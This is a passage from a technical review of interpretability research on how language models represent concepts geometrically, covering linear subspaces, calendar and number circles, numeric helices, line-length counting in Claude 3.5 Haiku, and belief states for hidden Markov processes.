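Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, tested 11 models on texts from six scientific topics. According to an earlier version, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, they analysed 12 layers in each model. The topics occupied low-dimensional subspaces and were linearly separable. The low dimension matters because separability alone is easy to achieve in a high-dimensional space. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a flat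 boundary can split almost any set of 4,097 points into any two groups.

Separation also grew when the prompt called for structured reasoning or safe behaviour, even though the content was the same. So the activations carry information about how the model is supposed to respond as well as about the subject. Saglam and colleagues also trained a probe on final-layer activations to catch malicious requests, and it substantially raised refusal rates on attacks that got past the model's own safety training. The probe was a small neural network, so its success doesn't show that harmfulness lies along a single direction. It also reads the activations without changing them.

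### Facts, and how often they occur in training

A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" connects two things, and researchers have asked whether a linear rule can take the model from one to the other. The rule they use is

o = Ws + b,

where s is the activation for the subject ("France") at an intermediate layer, o is the activation for the object ("Paris") at the last layer, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If W leaves every vector unchanged, this is the old word-analogy rule, with the same step b for every country. A general W is more permissive because it can also rotate and stretch the space. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2024 that such rules work well for some relations, such as country and capital, and poorly for others, such as company and CEO. The models had learned both kinds of fact well.

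*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), by Merullo and colleagues, examines whether training data explains why a linear rule fits some relations and not others. They counted how often each subject and its object appeared together in the text a model had seen, and measured how well the linear rule fitted at successive points in training. The more often a relation's pairs appeared together on average, the more likely the model was to represent that relation linearly. This held for GPT-J and OLMo 7B, where a linear rule fitted frequent pairs, such as countries and capitals, but not rare ones, such as companies and CEOs.

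The finding is valuable because Merullo and colleagues try to predict when a linear representation will appear, while most papers on the linear representation hypothesis add one more example or counterexample. It is still a correlation, and capitals differ from CEOs in ways other than frequency. For example, companies change CEOs far more often than countries move their capitals. Lee and colleagues list as open questions whether frequency causes the linear structure and whether anything else contributes.

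In the CEO case, the model could give the right answer, so it had the information in some form, but the linear method missed it. Failing to find a quantity with a linear method therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it.

### Categories inside categories

The same kind of rule can test whether models represent hierarchies, such as Osaka to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. The geometric theory of hierarchies covers only the vectors that score single tokens at the end of the network, so it leaves out intermediate layers and multi-token names like "Babe Ruth". Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They used hierarchies from five domains (locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms) and kept only the facts that a model could already recall.

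For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they used eight examples to estimate one linear rule from child to parent. They got the rule's matrix, W, by measuring how small changes in the child's activation alter the parent's. They then ran the rule backwards on activations for a parent such as "Japan" to get a direction in the space of child activations that represents "part of Japan". Because the direction comes from the rule, the method also works for parents that weren't among the examples. For locations, they estimated the rules from examples in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

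Sakata and colleagues identified a child's parent by picking the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the child's activation. To test whether the model uses these directions, they subtracted the true parent's direction at every layer and added a different parent's. The intervention counted as a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. They ran both tests with multiple-choice questions and with plain sentences such as "Osaka is part of". The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

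| Domain | Accuracy, multiple choice | Intervention success, multiple choice | Accuracy, plain sentence | Intervention success, plain sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% | 71% | 84% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% | 59% | 57% |
| People | 89% | 65% | 88% | 92% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% | 98% | 87% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% | 78% | 80% |

Accuracy barely depends on the prompt, but the interventions work much better with plain sentences. In the larger Qwen3 14B, interventions on organisms succeeded only 12% of the time with multiple-choice prompts. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear. The prompt probably explains part of the low success rate, because a cruder method, which averages the activations of a parent's children, went from 15% to 54% on the same model and domain when the prompt changed to a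 plain sentence.

Each parent has a single direction, but the directions for a whole domain occupy a larger subspace. Both scores were best when the researchers restricted W to about 150–250 dimensions, in models with 3,072 to 5,120 numbers per activation. Different domains use different subspaces. When Sakata and colleagues applied a rule from one domain to another, its accuracy in picking out the right parent often stayed fairly high, but interventions became much less effective at changing the model's answer, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked.

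The parent directions were still arranged similarly across domains. They clustered by branch, with Asia's subregions near one another, and spread out by level within each branch. This is a looser similarity than a shared direction, because the same arrangement can occur in different parts of the space.

### The layer mismatch

Sakata and colleagues got their best results with child activations from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from layer 25 of 40 in Qwen3 14B. The theory's proofs cover only the last layer, so they don't explain results like these. Lee and colleagues collect several other examples. Steering for sentiment and for less toxic text works best in the middle of the network and gets weaker towards the end. In a test of hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Researchers have most often found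 curved representations at the last layer, where the theory would lead us to expect straight ones.

The pattern has exceptions. Saglam and colleagues found that their topics became easier to separate in deeper layers, and Othello-GPT's board was clearest towards the end of the network. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* adds that the relevant layers may depend on the kind of information. In the very large model DeepSeek-V3, averaging the activations of sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning gives vectors that capture much of that grammar or meaning, but the encoding of grammar varies across the layers differently from the encoding of meaning.

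None of this contradicts the theorems, which don't imply that other layers lack linear structure or that the last layer must have the most. But it leaves most of the evidence without a theory to explain it. One informal idea is that models store information as directions because later layers can then retrieve it with little computation, using a weighted sum. This would favour linear representations in the middle of the network, where many layers still have to use the information, though Lee and colleagues call the idea largely speculative. Other researchers have explained why intermediate layers make better general-purpose representations, but not why those representations should be linear.

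Part of the mismatch may also come from how people measure it. A change to the activation in a middle layer passes through all the remaining layers, and attention can carry it to later tokens, while a change after the last layer can affect only the scores for the next token. Steering would therefore tend to work better in the middle layers even if a concept were equally linear in every layer. This can't explain the probe results, since a probe reads one layer at a time and doesn't depend on later layers.

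## When does a concept need more than one direction?

A line suits sentiment because a film review can be more or less positive. The days of the week form a cycle, with Sunday as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Suppose a model places the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0. Each day is about 51.4 degrees further round than the one before, and its two coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle.

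| Day | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

On the horizontal axis alone, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, and two other pairs of days also coincide. The two axes together separate all seven days. A single tilted axis could also separate them, but it would put them out of order. At a tilt of 10 degrees, the order is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

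A linear probe can still pick out each day. The readout along Tuesday's direction, (0.62, 0.78), is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Tuesday. The same method works for every day, so the circle, like the coiled spring, doesn't rule out linear decoding. But a linear probe is less accurate at predicting the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The best possible weighted sum has an R² of only 0.66, because the number drops from 6 to 0 between Sunday and Monday, which are neighbours on the circle.

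Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition of a linear representation combined two separate claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are mathematically linear, meaning that the vectors of features that occur together add up, and a more intense feature has a longer vector in the same direction. A circle, such as one representing the days of the week, violates the first claim but can satisfy the second. Each point lies on its own ray from the origin, so someone interested only in Tuesday can treat its ray as an ordinary direction. Olah considers the second claim much more important, since most interpretability methods would need little change if some features had several dimensions.

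### One plane or two lines?

Latitude and longitude also take up two directions, but nobody would lose much by studying them one at a time. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that separates such cases from the weekday circle. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point with one or more coordinates to each input in some class, such as all mentions of a weekday. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

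- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are Engels and colleagues' example.
- The points fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. This happens when each breed of dog has an axis to itself.

If no rotation and shift satisfies either condition, the feature is irreducible. The weekday circle fails the first condition because rotating the axes doesn't make its coordinates independent. For example, if a day's horizontal coordinate is 0.62, its vertical coordinate can only be 0.78 or −0.78.

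The second condition is awkward. Taken strictly, it would reduce even the ideal circle, because any two of the seven points lie on a line and could form a group of their own. Real activations are also too noisy to meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores instead. The separability index measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other, at whichever rotation makes this smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow band around a line. A good candidate for an irreducible feature scores high on the first and low on the second. (For the ideal circle, the band can hold two days out of seven, or 29% of the points.)

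Engels and colleagues looked for candidates with SAEs, which break a curve into pieces. Directions for neighbouring pieces of a circle have high cosine similarity, so the researchers grouped an SAE's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th when sorted using the two scores.

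Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B and again found the days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They found no other clear case of an irreducible feature. They don't know whether such features are rare, have more dimensions than their plots could show, or are missed by this grouping method.

### Does the model add by turning the circle?

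A circle would be convenient for calendar arithmetic, because moving five steps from Friday leads to Wednesday without a special rule for the end of the week. Small transformers trained only on this kind of wrap-around addition do use circles to compute it.

Engels and colleagues tested larger models with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly even though it has circles for both weekdays and months, so having a circle is not enough for a model to answer these questions reliably.

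For the two larger models, they then tested whether the circle carries the starting day. They took the activations on the starting day's token, reduced them to the top five principal components, and trained a linear probe to output the cosine and sine of the day's angle, which gave them a plane. To change Monday into Friday, they moved the activation's point in that plane to Friday's ideal position and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts, so that only the plane could convey the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, and usually more than replacing all five principal components. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

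The plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as the one fitted for the task. At layer 8, it shifted the difference between the two answers' scores by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When applied two layers earlier, the SAE plane still shifted the difference by 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

These interventions show that early layers use the circle to pass on the starting day, but not how later layers do the addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum, rather than rotating the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February.

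Feucht and colleagues first located the step where the model combines the two inputs. They trained small subspaces so that swapping in their contents from another prompt would change one input, such as the starting month. At the last token of the question, these swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after it, they could no longer change the inputs cleanly, but they could change the answer. If the model computed the answer by rotating a circle, the circle should be present at this step. Their probes found a circle on the starting month's token throughout the network, but didn't reliably find one at the last token until layers 22–25.

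They then moved activations between different tasks. When they copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and in such tests it gave the predicted month about as often as it normally gets month questions right. When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model output 14. In over 60% of these reverse tests it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both correspond to September. A twelve-month circle would put them at the same point, so this is the strongest evidence that the model uses ordinary numbers. The model often had the right sum even when its answer was wrong, which suggests that the errors come from converting the sum to a month.

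The sum lies on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 and 24 share a position because they end in the same digit. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain addition, then used the probes to steer the model's answers on the calendar tasks. For "four months after March", they could change the sum from 7 to 6 and the answer from July to June. They had to make the circles ten times their natural size to do this, so the circles alone may not determine the answer.

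They also traced the addition to 28 of the layer's feed-forward neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Switching these off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%.

The two papers are mostly compatible. Feucht and colleagues confirm that the weekday and month circles exist, and the swap from Monday to Friday would work whether the later layers turned the circle or converted Friday into a number. At least in Llama 3.1 8B, though, representing weekdays and months as circles doesn't mean the model calculates by moving around those circles. The computation still uses features with several dimensions, but their circles have the periods of the decimal system instead of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral 7B could work differently.

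### Numbers on a helix

Models may well use the same circles for ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with one cosine and one sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry gives a line, and each cosine–sine pair gives a circle. With one circle, the shape is an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. With four, it is a "generalized helix" that needs up to nine directions. The circle with period 2 needs only one direction, because whole numbers land on just two opposite points. The line records a number's size, and the circles record properties such as its last digit and whether it is even.

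Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J on addition problems. They replaced the first number's activation with the one predicted by the helix and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for its first nine principal components. The circles alone raised it by 6.83, so the line adds fairly little. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. They also found evidence for helices in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

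The helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. It did worse than the principal components on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the activations presumably contain further structure that the model uses for these tasks.

A periodic pattern alone would be much weaker evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined, and even in plain counts of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained several small models on the same data and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10). The probe scored 85 on a transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger.

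A periodic pattern in the average vectors doesn't guarantee that a probe can tell individual numbers apart. The average vector for numbers ending in 3 can differ clearly from the average for numbers ending in 4, even when the individual vectors vary so much that the two groups overlap. Fu and colleagues proved that a periodic pattern is necessary for such a probe to work but not sufficient. Their probes worked almost perfectly on large pretrained models, so the result is mainly a warning against inferring a usable circle from a plot of periods.

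### A sphere of stars and several scales

A sphere's surface has two intrinsic dimensions but spans three directions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a spherical representation of the sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They inserted the names of 188 celestial objects, including stars and constellations, into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", and fitted a linear map from the top eight principal components to each object's position on a unit sphere. They tested the map only on objects left out of the fit.

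In six of the models, the best layers gave an R² of 0.65–0.85 and a typical error of 12–21 degrees. For comparison, a random guess would typically be 90 degrees off, and a constellation has a radius of about 10–15 degrees. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also considered a flat sky chart, in which one coordinate would jump between the left and right edges, as longitude does. The distances between activations showed no trace of such a coordinate, which counts against a flat chart.

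The sphere's function is much less clear. With more general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, showed little sign of a sphere, yet when asked directly it gave coordinates within 1 degree for over 70% of the objects. The models' answers can locate objects far more precisely than the sphere does, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't test whether changing a position on the sphere changes an answer.

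Models also use several directions to represent some quantities that simply increase. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked elsewhere for equivalents of the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for character counts. They computed mean activations for several scales in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, then counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among the means.

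| Scale | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 |
| Column in a table | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 2–3 |
| Row in a table | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar suggest that a scale needs only one component when the model can work out the value from the token itself, without combining information from several positions. They base this on very few scales, and the bracket result is weaker than it looks. In one Gemma model, the means for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart, which resembles a yes-or-no feature more than a scale. Probes for depth were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53–57% accurate on new data. Order of magnitude had four or five components, but they didn't show the values in any clear order, so more components don't necessarily mean a more elaborate shape.

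### Position stored as size

The shapes so far all fit Olah's second claim, that features add and scale. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that doesn't fit this claim. Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector. The researchers trained them to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30.

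The obvious linear solution gives each position in the sequence its own subspace. The smallest networks instead used the same direction for a token wherever it appeared and marked its position by the length of its vector. A simplified version for the sequence "c, a, b" would be

h = 1·v(c) + 0.1·v(a) + 0.01·v(b),

where v(c) is the vector for token c. The network reads the largest term first, outputs "c", subtracts its vector and then finds "a" as the largest remaining term. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. It also works like the digits of 0.352, where no multiple of the number gives you the middle digit. Making v(a) ten times longer doesn't produce a more intense "a" but moves it to a different place in the sequence.

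To check this, they tried to replace tokens in the stored sequence, either by swapping linear subspaces or by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The figures below show how often these edits produced the intended sequence.

| Numbers in the running vector | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair of neighbours | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
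| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion edit works in the two smallest networks. In the largest ones, all three edits work, even though those networks have a separate subspace for each position. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the description of the code it is based on is the only correct one.

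This code and the weekday circle are both counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, but this code is more serious because an analysis that assumes linear subspaces would miss it completely. The evidence is limited to tiny networks on a task that always retrieves tokens in order, and Csordás and colleagues didn't look for the code in transformers.

### Adding shapes instead of directions

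Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a general form to the idea that an activation can combine several shapes. In an additive mixture of manifolds, the model has a large collection of low-dimensional shapes M₁, M₂, and so on, and each activation x is a sum of one point from each of a few active shapes:

x = Σ mᵢ, where mᵢ is a point on Mᵢ and i runs over the active shapes.

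Suppose the weekday circle lies in the first two dimensions of a three-dimensional space and sentiment is a ray along the third. A sentence about Tuesday with a sentiment of 2 then has the activation (0.62, 0.78, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (0.62, 0.78, 2). Projecting it onto the first two dimensions recovers the day, and projecting onto the third recovers the sentiment.

Now let every shape be a ray. Each point on the ray Mᵢ is a fixed direction vᵢ times a strength αᵢ that is zero or more, so mᵢ = αᵢvᵢ and the sum becomes

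x = Σ αᵢvᵢ.

This is the additive claim of the linear representation hypothesis, with one direction per feature, so the linear hypothesis is the special case in which no shape is curved. (Strictly, each ray must have an end, because the definition requires bounded shapes.)

The general case can look linear too, since Tuesday's point is also 0.62 times the first axis plus 0.78 times the second. But the two axes alone don't capture the dependence between the coordinates, whose squares always add up to 1. Treating the circle as a single object keeps this constraint. Engels and colleagues consider the circle irreducible because of this same dependence.

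Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it. Whether the smooth shapes exist is an open question, because researchers draw them through a limited number of points. For instance, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous circle. Even when a representation is a sum, it may not be possible to separate its parts. The onion code is also a sum, with one set of 30 possible points for each position, but all the sets lie along the same directions, so no projection can isolate the token at one position.

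## Do models track quantities the text never states?

To test whether a model tracks a hidden variable, one the prompt never states, researchers need cases where they can calculate the correct value themselves, as they could for the Othello board. They have since studied models that count the characters in a line, follow the hidden state of a random process, and estimate the mean and spread of a list of random numbers. These quantities change as the text goes on, so they resemble denoising progress more than weekdays do.

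### Knowing when to break a line

Suppose a text wraps at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. "Tin" still fits, but "aluminum" needs ten characters, counting the space before and the full stop after, so it has to go on the next line. Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt like this to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. The model needs the number of characters in the current line so far, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the word it is about to write, but its input states none of these.

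The researchers could compute all three from the text, but they didn't know which quantities the model tracked. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that the model placed line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line. They first used linear probes to look for a single direction and made little progress, partly because their targets mixed up the current position and the line width. Features learned without labels then showed that the model represents the two separately, and represents the width only on the line-break tokens.

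The model starts its count from token lengths, which are already encoded in its table of starting vectors. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle. Attention then approximately adds up the lengths. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights that determine which earlier tokens it reads. While the line is no more than about four tokens long, one head in the first layer reads from the last line break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. As the line grows, the head spreads its attention over the most recent tokens instead. Once it no longer reads from the line break at all, its output favours a count of about 40, adjusted down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

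Other heads do the same over different stretches of the line. Each head's output follows an almost straight path as the count rises, but these outputs change at different points in the line and in different directions, so their sum follows a curve. Five first-layer heads are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Second-layer heads refine the curve, and 11 heads from the two layers together reach an R² of 0.97. Probes trained on activations after the second layer still had a typical error of about 5 characters.

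### Why the curve ripples

If the model stored the count along a straight line from the origin, neighbouring counts would need to be far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, and the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each step, which would erase most of the difference in length. A curve avoids this problem because the vectors along it can all have the same length and differ in direction.

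A single circle isn't very good at this either. Give the count n the angle θ = 1.2n degrees, so that 150 counts fill half a circle, and represent it as (cos θ, sin θ). Neighbouring counts are then only 0.021 apart. Now add a second circle that turns five times as fast, and shrink everything so that the vectors still have length 1:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2.

Neighbouring counts are now 0.075 apart, 3.6 times as far as before, but similarity no longer falls steadily as counts get further apart. The inner product is 1 for two equal counts, about −0.10 for counts 30 apart, and back up to 0.65 for counts 60 apart.

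Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound in Haiku. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, vectors for counts further apart have negative similarity, and vectors for counts further apart still have positive similarity again. In a three-dimensional plot, the curve ripples. They also considered an ideal arrangement in which each count resembles only its neighbours, which takes about as many dimensions as there are counts. The best possible compression of this arrangement into five dimensions rippled too. The model's six dimensions are therefore a compromise between one, where neighbours blur together, and 150, which would use up a lot of space.

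### Comparing the count with the line width

The possible line widths lie on a similar curve, and some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the width. Every attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and the earlier tokens' vectors by another, then gives the most weight to the tokens whose results have the largest inner product with the current token's. In boundary heads, these matrices rotate the count curve relative to the width curve.

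On the slow circle from the example above, a count of 40 sits at 48 degrees and a width of 50 at 60 degrees. If a head turns every count forward by 12 degrees, 40 lines up with a width of 50, and 90 lines up with a width of 100. The head then attends most strongly to the line break when ten characters are left, whatever the width. Numbers on a straight line can't do this, because the product of count and width keeps growing as the count rises instead of peaking.

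Before a boundary head transforms them, the model's vectors for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterwards the similarity reaches almost 1, and it is highest between a width and a count slightly below it. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

A single boundary head can't clearly show how many characters remain, because its output is much the same with 5 left as with 17. The model uses sets of about three heads, each with a different offset, and their summed output clearly distinguishes the counts across the relevant range. This sum traces a curve as the number of characters remaining changes, and two principal components capture 92% of its variance. It needs fewer dimensions than the full count because it covers a much smaller range.

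About 90% of the way through the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. This makes it easy to decide whether to break the line, because the decision depends only on whether a single weighted sum, the word's length minus the characters remaining, is positive. Gurnee and colleagues used a flat boundary derived from average activations to distinguish real line breaks from other tokens, with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

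The evidence that the model uses these quantities is unusually good. Deleting either the count's subspace in one early layer or the plane for characters remaining had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. Swapping in the mean activation for a different number of remaining characters changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to cause an error. Some of the counting heads read from the string "@@", which appears in listings of code changes at places where a line count may have to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads read from it as well as from the line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break that should have come next. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most left the line break as the top prediction, and the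 few that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols or delimiters.

The account doesn't explain how the model combines several earlier lines into one width, or how it deals with words made of several tokens.

### Belief states

The text determines a line's length exactly, but it often leaves other hidden quantities uncertain. The best a model can then do is assign a probability to each possible value. Hidden Markov processes are a simple setting for studying this. The process has a few internal states, moves between them at random and emits a token at every step. An observer sees only the tokens, and the observer's belief state is the probability of each possible current state given the tokens so far.

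For example, a process might have two states. State 1 emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "b" with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. After each token, the process switches state with probability 0.1. An observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees an "a". The probability of being in state 1 and seeing "a" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for state 2 it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives (0.8, 0.2). The process may then have switched, so the probability of state 1 is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the new belief is (0.74, 0.26). Another "a" would change it to (0.84, 0.16), and a "b" to (0.43, 0.57).

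The general rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where η is the old belief, η′ is the new one, and x is the token. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

A belief over two states is a point on a line segment, and a belief over three is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-state process called Mess3. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state has its own token, which it emits 85% of the time. Every token the observer sees pulls the belief towards one corner. The set of reachable beliefs is therefore a fractal, made of three squeezed copies of itself, one for each possible last token, with three smaller copies inside each, and so on. The researchers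 could draw this fractal without looking at any model.

They trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per activation to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. They then ran it on every possible input, calculated the correct belief for each, and used ordinary linear regression to fit

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the activation at the last layer and b is the belief. The fitted beliefs reproduced the fractal, including much of its fine structure, from a two-dimensional subspace of the activations.

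Shai and colleagues tested whether a regression with 64 input variables could force any cloud of points into a triangle. When they shuffled the beliefs among the model's inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre. A map fitted to 20% of the model's inputs still worked on the other 80%, and snapshots from training showed the fractal emerging gradually.

In Mess3, a model that represented only its next-token probabilities would show much the same geometry as one that represented beliefs. So Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The distances between the model's representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) far better than they matched the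 distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The regression recovered the whole belief only from the activations of all layers joined together, so a probe on one layer would have missed it.

### Does the network use its belief?

Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states, the update rule and the expected shape in advance, which are close to the best conditions for this kind of search. They didn't test whether the network uses what they found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this on the same trained Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They used a fitted map to move activations to chosen beliefs, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the new belief implies. Ordinary regression recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but moving activations along the directions it found had almost no effect on the output.

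This comes from how regression assigns weights. For each principal component of the activations, the weight is

w = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of inputs and λ is zero in ordinary regression. A component that hardly varies can therefore get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. In this network, one direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the squared weight. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which keeps the denominator from getting too small.

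Emneby and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that gave the best interventions. The resulting triangle was visibly distorted, but steering now moved the predictions mostly in line with the theory, and the average squared error fell from 0.214 to 0.002. So the network does use a plane that represents its belief, and the most accurate probe points almost at right angles to it. Testing on held-out sequences wouldn't have revealed the problem, because ordinary regression predicted the belief better there too.

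A transformer can also use a belief without computing it by the exact rule. The rule updates the belief one token at a time, while a transformer processes tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that attention heads carry out a partial, parallel version of the update. By adapting the optimal equations to the limits of attention, the researchers could predict the attention pattern and the geometry of the representations in detail.

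A good probe score may not show that the model learned anything. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state processes and recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on how much the tokens revealed about the state. Probes on an untrained copy did about as well, and probes given only the last four tokens did better, sometimes by a wide margin. For these processes, the recent tokens largely determine the belief, and even a network with random weights preserves information about those tokens. The training snapshots of Mess3 rule out this explanation for the fractal, but many probing papers have no such control.

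### Beliefs in pretrained models

The networks described so far were trained on the process they had to predict. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead used an ordinary language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and put long sequences from hidden Markov processes into its prompts. They recovered a noisy version of the fractal from layer 20. When they copied a low-dimensional part of the activation from one sequence into another, in most layers the prediction shifted towards the one the copied belief implied.

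For a process that required a long memory, a probe could already read the belief in the first three layers, but replacing even the entire activation there didn't shift the prediction as expected. The same replacement failed in another model, OLMo-2-1B, despite high probe scores. Dai and colleagues also compared several algorithms that Qwen3 might be using, and concluded that it relies on something closer to a weighted window of recent tokens instead of updating its belief optimally. A hidden variable defined by the optimal calculation may therefore only approximate the one the model uses.

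For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states, and there could be too many for a model to fit a belief over all of them into an activation. A belief over all combinations of five factors with three states each needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each factor need only 5 × 2 = 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that a trained transformer converged on the 10-dimensional representation, even when the factors depended on one another. This would help beliefs fit into an activation, but researchers still wouldn't know which factors to look for.

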